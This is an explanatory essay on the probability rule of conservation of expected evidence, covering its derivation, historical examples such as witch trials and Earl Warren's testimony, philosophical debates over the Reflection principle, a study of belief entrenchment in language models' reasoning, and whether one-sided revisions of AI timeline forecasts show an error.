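# Conservation of expected evidence and its use in updating on AI progress and risk

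## What does conservation of expected evidence say, and what does it allow?

Conservation of expected evidence is a rule of probability theory about how people should change their minds. A person's current confidence in a claim must equal the average of the confidence levels they might hold after seeing some evidence, weighted by how likely they think they are to end up at each level. Someone who expects, on average, to be more confident tomorrow should therefore be more confident today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, named the rule in 2007, though the mathematics is much older.

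People invoke the rule in two disputes about artificial intelligence. In one, critics accuse forecasters of repeatedly revising their estimates in a direction they could have foreseen. In the other, people including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ask which events should change anyone's mind about the danger. Both disputes depend on exactly what the rule permits, which is more than the slogans about it suggest.

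A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. The *prior* is the credence before a piece of evidence, the *posterior* is the credence after it, and an *update* is the change from one to the other. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of an observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, so a ratio of 1 leaves the credence unchanged.

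### The derivation

Let H be a hypothesis and E a possible observation. E either happens or it does not, so the probability of H splits into two parts:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

The probability of H given E, written P(H|E), is by definition P(H and E) divided by P(E). Multiplying both sides by P(E) gives P(H and E) = P(H|E)P(E), and the same step works for not-E. Substitute both into the first line:

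P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not-E)P(not-E)

On the left is the prior. On the right are the two possible posteriors, each multiplied by the probability of ending up there. Since P(E) and P(not-E) add up to 1, subtracting P(H) from both sides gives a version in terms of changes:

0 = [P(H|E) − P(H)]P(E) + [P(H|not-E) − P(H)]P(not-E)

The expected change is zero. Where more than two observations are possible, there is simply one term for each.

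Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 40% chance that a patient has an infection, and orders a test that comes back positive for 80% of infected patients and 30% of uninfected patients. The chance of a positive result is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 50%. Infected patients account for 0.32 of that 0.50, so a positive result raises her estimate to 64%. They account for 0.08 of the 0.50 chance of a negative result, so a negative result lowers it to 16%. Her estimate is equally likely to rise or fall by 24 points, so its expected value after the test is the average of 64% and 16%, which is the 40% she started with.

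### Witches and saboteurs

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, introduced the rule through the German witch trials. He drew on Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit who heard the confessions of condemned women and in 1631 anonymously published the *Cautio Criminalis*, an attack on the courts. *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, a modern English extract from that book, follows a typical defendant whom Spee names Gaia. The judges count a bad life as evidence against her, but they also count a good one, since witches like to appear virtuous. If she is afraid in prison, they blame a guilty conscience, and if she is calm, they call it the usual bravado of witches. A woman who flees on hearing that someone has denounced her is presumed guilty, while one who stays is said to be held in place by the devil. Even a successful defence hurts Gaia, because the judges say that an innocent woman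 would not be so eloquent.

If E is Gaia's fear and H is her guilt, treating both her fear and her calm as evidence of guilt is an arithmetic mistake. P(H) is a weighted average of P(H|E) and P(H|not-E), so they cannot both be higher than P(H). A judge who knows that he will think worse of Gaia however she behaves should think worse of her already, or else admit that her behaviour is no guide. If he insists that calm is a sign of guilt, he has to count terror in her favour. Yudkowsky points out that anyone following a single trial would hear only one branch of the argument, while the confessor could hear them all. He gives this as the reason scientists write down their predictions in advance.

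However, the rule doesn't protect Gaia from a judge who was certain of her guilt before the trial began. His credence stays at 100% whatever the evidence, so his expected credence after the trial equals his credence before it, as the rule requires. A terrible prior can satisfy conservation of expected evidence because the rule only tests whether credences are consistent with each other.

Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), concerns a more recent injustice, the removal of Japanese Americans from the coast. Arguing for the removal, Earl Warren told a congressional committee in San Francisco on 21 February 1942 that the lack of sabotage in California since the war began was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". The essay takes the quotation from a textbook by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and responds by comparing likelihoods. A fifth column,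 a hidden network working for the enemy, might well hold back for a time. But an absence of sabotage is even more likely if there is no fifth column, so it is evidence against one. The equation gives the same answer, because if sabotage would have raised Warren's credence in a fifth column, its absence had to lower it.

How strongly missing evidence counts against something's existence depends on how likely that thing was to leave evidence. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* notes that fossils form so rarely that a gap in the fossil record is very weak evidence of absence.

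The essay calls Warren governor, but he was still attorney general when he testified (Warren, 1942, *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*). He took it for granted that the Axis powers had planned sabotage for California, rather than inferring a plot from the absence of attacks. He inferred from that absence only that the sabotage would come later, reasoning that small attacks now would alert the authorities and spoil a large one.

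Part of Warren's argument is sound. Suppose an official gives 50% to there being no fifth column, 25% to a disciplined one that would certainly lie low until an invasion, and 25% to a disorderly one that had a one-in-five chance of staying quiet so far. After the quiet, these probabilities become 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%. A disciplined fifth column is now more probable, as Warren thought, but the probability of any fifth column has fallen from 50% to 37.5%. He could still have consistently called the quiet ominous if he thought the disciplined kind far more destructive, but then he would have had to call an outbreak of petty sabotage a relief, which he probably would not have told the committee.

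Another passage of the testimony fits Spee's pattern more closely. Warren had asked roughly forty district attorneys and forty sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about disloyalty, and was told that none had. He found this "almost unbelievable" and contrasted it with the many helpful informants among Germans and Italians. Reports of disloyalty would presumably have alarmed him too.

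### What was new in 2007

The mathematics behind conservation of expected evidence was not new. When a commenter complained of finding no trace of such a law, Yudkowsky replied that he was coining the phrase and was "certainly not the first person to point out the law". *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum that carries his essays, lists the older names as the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

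Probability theorists also call this result the martingale property. A martingale is a sequence of numbers whose expected next value, given everything known so far, is its present value, as with a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Hart and Rinott (2022) remark in passing in *Posterior Probabilities* that the successive posteriors of a Bayesian (someone who moves to P(H|E) on seeing E) are "as is well known" a martingale. The equation therefore holds at every step, whatever the evidence has been so far.

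Yudkowsky added a way to use the identity against bad arguments, which is to ask what the speaker would have concluded from the opposite observation. He also argued that researchers can only seek evidence "to test a theory, not to confirm it", because no experiment raises the expected posterior. An experiment can still change how widely the possible posteriors are spread. If someone is 50% sure that a ball is under a cup, their expected posterior before lifting the cup is also 50%, but after lifting it they will be at either 0% or 100%.

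An early commenter objected that the equation relates probabilities held at a single moment, and so cannot govern what happens when news arrives. Yudkowsky answered that today's P(H|E) ought to be the credence one adopts after seeing E. The objection deserves more credit than it got, because that "ought" is an extra premise. The algebra alone does not constrain people who will forget or misread the evidence. Their case needs a further principle, such as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which ties present credence directly to future credence.

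### Updates that anyone could see coming

Conservation of expected evidence requires a balance that involves the size of the possible updates as well as their direction. LessWrong's entry includes this point, but closes with the advice that anyone who can anticipate updating in a particular direction should "just go ahead and update now". Taken literally, this advice is wrong, and it is the most common misreading of the rule.

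Suppose someone is 95% confident in a general law, and a test would refute the law half the time if it were false and never if it were true. The chance of a refutation is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. A refutation would lower their confidence to zero, and any other result would raise it to 0.95 / 0.975, or about 97.4%. This person can be 97.5% sure that the next update will be upwards, yet has no reason to change their confidence in advance, because a rise of about 2.44 points with probability 0.975 offsets a fall of 95 points with probability 0.025.

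If the test is repeated, a second pass raises the credence to 98.7% and a third to 99.3%. At the outset, there is a 95% chance that ten tests in a row will all come out favourably, in which case the credence would rise every time. The reasoner would look like someone who keeps failing to learn an obvious lesson, but would have done nothing wrong. To show that a reasoner broke the rule, a critic has to show that the *average* change was not zero, which requires accounting for the large moves that were possible but did not occur.

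It is also a mistake to dismiss a test because it can never return a "no", since the absence of a "yes" is itself evidence and can balance a "yes". Suppose an ornithologist thinks it 50% likely that a rare owl lives in a wood, and leaves a recorder there overnight. The recorder has a 40% chance of catching the owl's call if the owl is present, and no chance if it is absent. No recording could prove that the owl is absent, but silence would still make its presence less likely. She has a 20% chance of hearing a call, which would raise her probability to 100%, and an 80% chance of hearing nothing, which would lower it to 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these average to the 50% she started with.

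What balances observing E is *not observing E*, and nobody needs to observe not-E. Written out in full, the rule is:

P(H) = P(H|E observed)P(E observed) + P(H|E not observed)P(E not observed)

The longer form matters whenever facts reach people through a filter. If a colleague only ever passes on good news, a week without word from him is slight evidence that something has gone badly, and good news from him is weaker evidence than the same news from someone who reports everything. If someone would say "yes" whatever the truth was, their "yes" provides no evidence.

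### Large changes of mind, and movement towards the truth

The rule also limits how often a careful reasoner can expect to change her mind dramatically. Let p be the prior and r the probability that the posterior will be at least x times as large. The cases where it is that large contribute at least r × x × p to the average posterior, and the other cases contribute at least zero. The average must equal p, so r × x cannot exceed 1, and r is at most 1/x.

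Someone who gives a claim a 5% probability therefore has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 50%, and someone at 1% has at most a one-in-fifty chance. The bound covers all future evidence, because the same argument applies at the moment the credence first reaches 50%. Someone who is 95% confident of a claim gives 5% to its denial, so their chance of ever falling to 50% or below is also at most one in ten. A person who gives a claim 1% and also thinks next year's news is quite likely to raise their credence to 50% has made a mistake.

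The philosopher A. J. Ayer raised the puzzle of why anyone should gather evidence if doing so leaves their expected credence unchanged. The statistician I. J. Good answered that, for someone who has to act, the expected value of an extra piece of data is never negative. Fernandez (2019), in the LessWrong post *The Principle of Predicted Improvement*, wanted an answer that didn't refer to action, and conjectured one that Mark Sellke then proved. The result is that the credence a reasoner expects to have in *whichever hypothesis is true* is at least as high after an observation as before it, and strictly higher unless the observation is irrelevant.

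The doctor's test shows how this fits with the rule. If the patient is infected, the doctor's credence in infection will on average rise from 40% to 0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 16%, or 54.4%. If not, it will on average fall to 0.3 × 64% + 0.7 × 16%, or 30.4%. Both changes are towards the truth. She doesn't know which case she is in, so she weights the two averages by 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 40% again. Her expected credence in the true answer, whichever it is, still rises from 52% to about 63.5%.

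Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, make the same point with two people. Alice does not know whether the claim is true, and Carroll knows that it is. Both predict how confident Alice will be after the next signal. Alice expects no change on average, while Carroll expects her to become more confident, and both are right because they average over different probabilities. The proof uses the fact that a posterior of q is q/p times as likely under Carroll's probabilities as under Alice's, where p is Alice's prior. In the doctor's case, a posterior of 64% has a probability of 80% if the patient is infected and 50% overall, and 80/50 equals 64/40.

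Carroll's average therefore equals Alice's average of q², divided by p. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, which here is p², so Carroll's average is at least p. It exceeds p by the variance of Alice's posterior divided by p, so the more widely a test spreads her possible posteriors, the further it can be expected to move her towards the truth. The same ratio also gives the 1/x bound, because a posterior of x times p can be at most 1/x as probable for Alice as for Carroll. Hart and Rinott credit the result about averages to earlier work, including a 2014 paper by Francetich and Kreps, and say that none of the colleagues they asked had heard of it.

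Anyone looking back on a settled question is in Carroll's position. They will usually find that even a perfect reasoner's credences drifted towards the answer, so the drift alone doesn't show that she updated too slowly.

But this guarantee holds only for an observer who knows that the claim is true and nothing more. Hart and Rinott give an example with three equally likely states, which can be read as no infection, a bacterial infection and a viral infection. The probability of a positive test is 3/8, 3/4 and 1/2 respectively. The prior probability of infection is 66.7%. A positive result raises it to 76.9%, and a negative result lowers it to 54.5%. If the infection is in fact viral, the two results are equally likely and the expected posterior is 65.7%, so the doctor should on average become slightly less sure that the patient is infected, even though the patient is.

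Credence in a false hypothesis can also rise for a while. With only two hypotheses, credence in the false one falls on average at every step, but Hart and Rinott show in the later paper that with more than two, the expected credence in a false hypothesis can rise, fall and rise again, even in repeated coin tosses. For example, tossing a coin that lands heads 55% of the time can at first strengthen the belief that the figure is 60%, because the early tosses mostly eliminate guesses that are further off. In their coin-tossing case, credence in 60% eventually goes to zero, but this may take a great many tosses.

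## When may a reasoner rightly expect its own beliefs to shift?

Van Fraassen proposed the Reflection Principle in 1984, in a paper called "Belief and the Will". It asks people to treat their future selves as experts. If Cr₀ stands for a person's credences now and Cr₁ for her credences at some later time, then for any claim A and any number r:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

On the supposition that she will be 70% confident tomorrow of rain on Saturday, for example, she should be 70% confident of it now.

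She will not usually know what her later credence will be, but she can give a probability to each value it might take. Her present credence is then a sum over those values:

Cr₀(A) = Σ Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) × Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r)

Reflection lets her replace the first factor with r:

Cr₀(A) = Σ r × Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r)

The right-hand side is her expected later credence. Reflection therefore implies conservation of expected evidence, as Briggs (2009) points out in *Distorted Reflection*. Reflection also extends the rule to the credences she will actually have, whether or not she arrives at them properly.

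Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that each look fair to the person accepting them but together guarantee a loss. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that her credence in rain on Saturday will be 40% tomorrow. She also thinks that, if this happens, the chance of rain will really be 80%. A bookmaker can then offer her three bets:

- Today she pays 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, on the understanding that she gets her money back if her credence tomorrow is not 40%.
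- Today she also bets 20 cents, at even odds, that her credence tomorrow will be 40%.
- Tomorrow, if her credence is 40%, she sells the ticket back for 40 cents.

If her credence becomes 40%, she loses 40 cents on the ticket and wins 20 on the side bet. If it doesn't, she gets a refund on the ticket and loses 20 cents on the side bet. She therefore loses 20 cents in both cases, whatever the weather. Her loss equals the chance that her credence becomes 40% multiplied by the gap between 80% and 40%. If the first figure were lower than the second, the bookmaker would take the other side of each bet.

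### Spaghetti, LSQ and Shangri-La

Philosophers soon thought of people who violate Reflection without seeming to do anything wrong. William Talbott (1991) imagined someone eating spaghetti who knows that she will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that she eats spaghetti one night in ten. Her credence that she had it tonight will then fall to 10%, so under Reflection it should be 10% now, while she is still eating. David Christensen (1991) imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under Reflection, someone who is certain that she is about to take LSQ should already be 99% confident that she can fly.

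Van Fraassen (1995) likened most of these cases to that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would drive him mad, and offered a new defence of Reflection that did not rely on Dutch books. Frank Arntzenius's 2003 example is harder to blame on a failing in the person. Guardians toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains (heads) or by the sea (tails). If she goes by the sea, they will replace her memories of the journey with memories of the mountains as she arrives. The coin lands heads, so she goes by the mountains and keeps her real memories. On the way she is certain that the coin landed heads. Once she arrives, she knows that she would remember mountains in either case, so Arntzenius argues that her credence in heads should return to 50%, a change she could have foreseen throughout the journey.

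*I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, a talk published as a blog post, disputes that the traveller should change her mind, since she learns nothing on arrival that she didn't expect. It compares two robots that collect tennis balls. One keeps the location of a basket in its register until it meets evidence against that location, while the other wipes its register at every instant and stores only what it can currently sense. The first robot does the job better and seems no less rational.

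Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, defends the same view with a bet. Someone builds a perfect duplicate of himself and afterwards becomes unsure which of the two he is. On Monday he would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if he once went to school, and on Saturday he would sell it for 60 cents, losing 30 cents because of news he knew was coming. If Schwarz is right, the traveller should stay certain of the mountains, and her case is no exception to conservation of expected evidence.

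The spaghetti eater's case is different because she really will lose the memory. A bookmaker could sell her a ticket on spaghetti for nearly a dollar tonight and buy it back for 10 cents once she has forgotten, but it would be absurd for her to avoid this loss by doubting tonight that she is eating spaghetti. Briggs explains why the sure loss does not count against her by distinguishing Dutch books that reveal *incoherence*, meaning credences that clash with one another, from those that reveal only *self-doubt*, a suspicion that one's credences are or will be incoherent. Ann's bets reveal only self-doubt, because they exploit her suspicion that tomorrow's credence will be a mistake. There is nothing wrong with having such a suspicion if it is well founded.

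### Repairing the principle

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, repairs Reflection for people who expect to lose information. He distinguishes treating someone as an expert, whose opinions one simply adopts, from treating them as a *guru*, whose opinions one adopts after allowing for what they don't know. If P is a person's present probability function, P′ a probability function she might have later, and X the information she has now but will lack then, the amended principle is:

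P(H | I will have P′) = P′(H | X)

In Elga's example, a diner remembers having sushi but will later forget the meal and doubt that he had it. His future self would be confident if he got his present memories back, so the diner can be confident now.

Reasoners who lose track of time require a further amendment. Elga describes someone without a watch who gives a train a 50% chance of ever arriving and knows that, if it comes, it will come in exactly an hour. After 55 minutes with no train, she will be unsure whether the hour has passed, and her credence will have slipped to, say, 40%. She can foresee this drop, but it gives her no reason to be less hopeful at the start. She should ask what she would believe after 55 minutes *if she knew exactly how much time had passed*.

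Neither amendment helps with bad judgement, as when a man foresees that by midnight he will be drunkenly sure he is fit to drive. Briggs covers such cases with a correction term:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is how much the person expects a later credence of r to exceed what her evidence will then support. Suppose she is 90% sure that a magician, Persi, knows how a coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess, and be right half the time. She also knows he is so eloquent that she will believe him completely whatever he reports. If he reports heads, her credence in heads will be 100% but her evidence will support only 95%, so D is 5 points. In the LSQ case, D cancels out the drug's whole effect, so expecting to take it doesn't change her credence in flying.

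Averaging Briggs's formula over all values of r shows that the expected shift in a person's credence equals the expected value of D. Someone who expects to become ten points more confident on average must therefore also expect to be ten points *too* confident on average, relative to what her evidence will support. If she expects to make mistakes but has no idea in which direction, the mistakes cancel out on average and she should still expect no shift.

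Briggs still faults some reasoners who expect their beliefs to shift. In an example adapted from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are justified in doing so. If she expects to find sound evidence against the hypothesis and to reason well about it, she should lower her credence today, before that evidence turns up.

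Conservation of expected evidence thus binds a reasoner who is certain in advance of five things:

- She will be considering the same set of hypotheses.
- Whatever she takes as evidence will be true.
- She will update by Bayes' rule, moving to P(H|E) when she learns E and nothing more.
- She will not lose information, including her knowledge of what time it is.
- She will know what her own credences are and which evidence she has received.

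These things justify her in predicting a shift in her beliefs only if she expects them. If someone secretly drugs her drink, she may well change her mind irrationally, but she has no reason to predict the change because she doesn't suspect the drugging.

### Evidence that is hard to read

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Most students at Oxford accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most at Harvard rejected it. Once he had chosen Oxford, he could predict that he would come to accept the distinction, although his choice was no evidence for or against it. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) uses this case to show how ordinary such shifts are. People can even foresee a shift without knowing which side they will join. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst imagines someone who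 is undecided about abortion and guns and treats the two questions as unrelated. He knows he will probably end up with either the Republican view on both or the Democratic view on both, so he expects to grow more confident that the two views go together.

Dorst argues that some foreseeable shifts are rational because evidence can be *ambiguous*, meaning that a person cannot tell how she should respond to it. In his main example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters with gaps, such as P_A_ET, can be completed into an English word. There is a word if a fair coin landed heads, and none if it landed tails. If Haley finds one ("planet"), she knows she should be certain there is a word. If she doesn't, she may wonder whether she is missing something obvious.

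Suppose Haley finds the word half the time when there is one. On the standard treatment, she learns only whether she found one. Dorst adds that strings with a solution look slightly more like words, and that Haley can respond to this resemblance without being sure she has seen it.

| What happens | Chance | Credence in a word, standard treatment | Credence in a word, Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
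| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word, but Haley misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Haley finds the word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12, or about 58% |

Dorst's version of Haley is never less accurate than the standard one, and is more accurate when she misses a word. But before she sees the string, she can expect her credence to rise by 8 points on average. Dorst proves that this expected rise depends on the ambiguity. For a reasoner who always knows which credence is rational, trusting her later opinions to improve her accuracy and decisions is equivalent to obeying Reflection. Under ambiguity, she can trust those opinions and still violate Reflection.

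He also ran an experiment in which some participants saw solvable strings only when a coin had landed heads, and others only when it had landed tails. The first group's average credence in heads ended up at 57.7%, and the second group's at 36.3%. Credences diverged much less in a comparison group that drew marbles from urns, where the evidence was sometimes weak but never ambiguous. This is good evidence that such puzzles shift people's beliefs in a predictable direction, but it can't show that people are right to shift them.

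*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on LessWrong, denies that foreseeable shifts in belief are rational. In Dorst's model a string looks like a word exactly when there is one, which leaves unclear what Haley actually observes. It might be a vague feeling of familiarity. If so, she can have a prior for each combination of feeling and answer, and those priors determine how she should respond to the feeling. This removes both the ambiguity and the foreseeable shift. On this view, people's credences may well drift in practice, but only because nobody can keep track of so many priors.

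A commenter tried to turn the objection into a sure profit. If Haley expects to end up 52% confident of heads, he would buy a ticket on heads from her now for 50 cents and, for another 48 cents, the right to a ticket on tails after the search. He would then have paid 98 cents for a certain dollar. But Haley has no reason to sell the second ticket so cheaply, because she now thinks it has a 50% chance of costing her a dollar, even if she may later think that chance is lower. The commenter would do better to wait until after the search and buy at the price that matches her credence then. With the numbers in the table, he would make about 8 cents a round on average, although he would lose about 17 cents whenever there was no word.

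This weakness arises because, oddly, Haley's credence in the model is one third only when there is no word, so anyone who saw that credence, including Haley, would know this. Dorst can reply that a person may know her credence and still doubt that it is the rational one. That is plausible for someone with a hunch, but it makes the exception hard to use, since nobody can check which foreseeable shifts it covers.

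Ambiguity also justifies less predictable drift than the title *Rational Polarization* suggests. If Haley trusts her later opinions on every question, her chance of moving from credence p to credence t or higher is still at most p/t, the same limit that applies to any Bayesian. She cannot be at 50% now and 90% sure of reaching 90%, because that would require a present credence of at least 81%. To get large drifts that she can confidently predict, Dorst has her solve many puzzles and forget each string before seeing the next. He also has to replace trust on every question with a weaker standard, under which each step need only be expected to make her more accurate on the questions she cares about.

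### Changing one's mind by thinking

People also change their minds without observing anything new. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. Thinking cannot reveal the output if it depends on an unseen coin toss, but it can if the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. The second kind of uncertainty is called *logical uncertainty*.

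Standard probability theory does not account for learning by reasoning alone. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Any true claim about a digit of pi follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Real people have to work such things out, and they can rightly change their beliefs when they learn from a new argument that something follows from what they already knew.

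Newly imagined hypotheses cause a different problem. Suppose a doctor gives 60% to a bacterial infection and 40% to a viral one, and a colleague then suggests a reaction to medication. If she gives this 20% and keeps the other two in proportion, they fall to 48% and 32%. No test has come back, and she couldn't have averaged over this outcome beforehand because she hadn't considered the third possibility. Reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of" would have softened the change, but she would have struggled to say how likely each test result was under a hypothesis she couldn't specify. Schwarz, who otherwise wants people to stick to their earlier beliefs, allows that acquiring new concepts may be an exception.

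Garrabrant and colleagues recover a version of the rule, at least for logical uncertainty. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a stock market, where a share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner keeps revising its prices while a slow process proves theorems one by one. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it. They prove that such reasoners exist by giving an algorithm for one.

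Among the consequences is a theorem called "no expected net update". In the notation of *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, it is:

ℙₙ(φₙ) ≈ₙ 𝔼ₙ(ℙ_f(n)(φₙ))

Here φₙ is the nth in a list of statements that a computer can generate efficiently, ℙₙ and 𝔼ₙ give the reasoner's credences and expectations on day n, and f(n) is some later day. ≈ₙ means that the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. So a logical inductor eventually stops expecting further thought to raise or lower its credences on average, even though it knows that further thought will change them.

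The theorem shows that the gap eventually becomes small, but not when, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their bounds on the speed of convergence are poor. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The result is about endless lists of statements, so it guarantees nothing to a person with one hard question and a month to think about it. The theorem is a good argument for the rule as an ideal, but it can't show that someone whose views drifted during that month reasoned badly.

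A reasoner can also expect no net change in its beliefs while completely distrusting its later beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* describes a reasoner that gives a statement 50% probability and is certain that it will later work out whether the statement is true and believe the opposite. Its expected later credence is 50%, so it expects no net update, although it also expects to be entirely wrong. Logical inductors avoid this problem because they satisfy a separate self-trust theorem. Roughly, if they learn that they will later give a statement more than some probability, they give it at least that probability now.

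*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes the rule as a requirement for programs that estimate quantities from incomplete arguments. Under this requirement, a program should be unable to predict how considering further arguments will change its estimate.

### A test on language models

Language models write out their reasoning, which makes it possible to check whether thinking moves them in a predictable direction. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, took the opinion a model expressed at the start of its reasoning as the prior and the opinion at the end as the posterior. They then fitted a straight line to the results:

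change in belief = slope × starting belief + constant

He and colleagues call the slope the Martingale Score. If the rule holds, the score should be zero. A positive score indicates *belief entrenchment*, their term for models' tendency to move further towards whichever side they already favoured.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and the Scout and Maverick versions of Meta's Llama 4. They answered forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, debated opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and judged whether a machine learning conference should accept particular papers. Sometimes a model reasoned alone, step by step, and sometimes it debated a copy of itself. The researchers also varied the instructions, telling some models to think critically and others to stick to their initial view.

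When models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. A slope of 0.1 means a model starting at 80% tends to move 5 points further upwards than one starting at 30%. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect may build up over a long answer. Asking models to think critically made little difference overall, with an average slope of 0.072 compared with 0.075 without any instruction. Debate seems to have helped with forecasting, where none of the 18 slopes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

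Higher slopes also went with less accurate forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On forecasting questions where the models reasoned alone, a slope of zero went with a score slightly better than 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 with a score worse than that. This matters because a positive slope could also arise if a model's first guesses were too cautious. Such a model would rightly become more confident as it reasoned, but its forecasts should then have improved. He and colleagues say they did not show the same link between slope and accuracy for paper decisions.

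In this study, a separate judge model, GPT-4o, read each passage and scored the belief it expressed between 0 and 1; the models did not state their own probabilities. GPT-4o's scores correlated with those of other judge models and two human raters at between 0.72 and 0.88. Random errors in scoring the starting belief would push the slope down, so they cannot explain the positive results. A more serious worry is that people and models tend to write more firmly when they reach a conclusion, so some of the measured entrenchment may be a matter of style. Human raters reading the same text would also mistake firmer writing for stronger belief.

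A violation can also leave the slope at zero. If a model became 5 points more confident on every question, whatever its initial confidence, the whole drift would appear in the constant.

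## Do one-sided revisions of AI forecasts show an error?

Over the past few years, many forecasters have repeatedly moved their predicted dates for advanced AI earlier. Critics say that anyone who keeps revising a forecast in the same direction should have made the full change at once. In November 2026 several well-known forecasters sharply shortened their *AI timelines*, their forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction but told them, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago."

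Conservation of expected evidence supports this complaint only if the forecasters could have expected, on average, to become more confident of a *fixed* claim, such as "AI will outperform humans at every task by 2030". Most published forecasts instead give a median date, by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely. A forecaster's current median doesn't have to equal the average of the medians they might hold later.

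### Why a median date can drift

Suppose a forecaster thinks that a technology has a 10% chance of arriving each year until it does. The chance of arrival within n years is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 46.9% for six years and 52.2% for seven, so her median is year 7. If the technology doesn't arrive in the first year, the same calculation applies starting a year later, and her median becomes year 8.

| | Now | No arrival in year 1 (90% likely) | Arrival in year 1 (10% likely) | Average of the two |
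|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | Year 7 | Year 8 | Year 1 | Year 7.3 |
| Mean date | Year 10 | Year 11 | Year 1 | Year 10 |
| Probability of arrival by year 7 | 52.2% | 46.9% | 100% | 52.2% |

She can be 90% sure that her median will move later, and after ten uneventful years she will have moved it later ten times. She has made no mistake, because her mean date and her probability for "by year 7" both satisfy the rule. To an onlooker, though, she will seem to be always predicting that the technology is seven years away.

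A median can also be likely to move earlier. Suppose someone gives 49% to arrival in 2030 and 51% to arrival in 2060, so his median is 2060. He expects news that has a 96% chance of raising his credence in 2030 to 51% and a 4% chance of ruling out 2030. His median will almost certainly move thirty years earlier, although his credence in 2030 will have risen by only two percentage points.

Mean dates would be safer, but a forecaster who gives any probability to "never" has no mean date. A critic therefore needs forecasters' probabilities of arrival by particular dates. As the example shows, uneventful years push medians later, so a long run of earlier medians needs another explanation. The obvious one is that progress was repeatedly faster than forecasters expected.

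### What the surveys and scores show

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Together, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that this date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Some of the shift may reflect who answered, since AI Impacts invited researchers from six conferences instead of two, but ChatGPT had also come out between the surveys.

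Before 2022 there was no such trend. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included people who had answered a similar one in 2016. Their combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. Among researchers surveyed for the first time, the date was 2060. The surveys thus show several flat years followed by a jump, which is not evidence that anyone foresaw it.

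AI Impacts surveyed more than a thousand researchers again in December 2024. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd's (2026) review of forecasts from the preceding 18 months, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

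Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, also scored the forecasts he made for the panel behind *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel asks computer scientists, economists and other specialists for monthly predictions. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panellists expected a lower score, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 53% a year before then.

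Forecasts of revenue and use were also too low, but by a smaller margin. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

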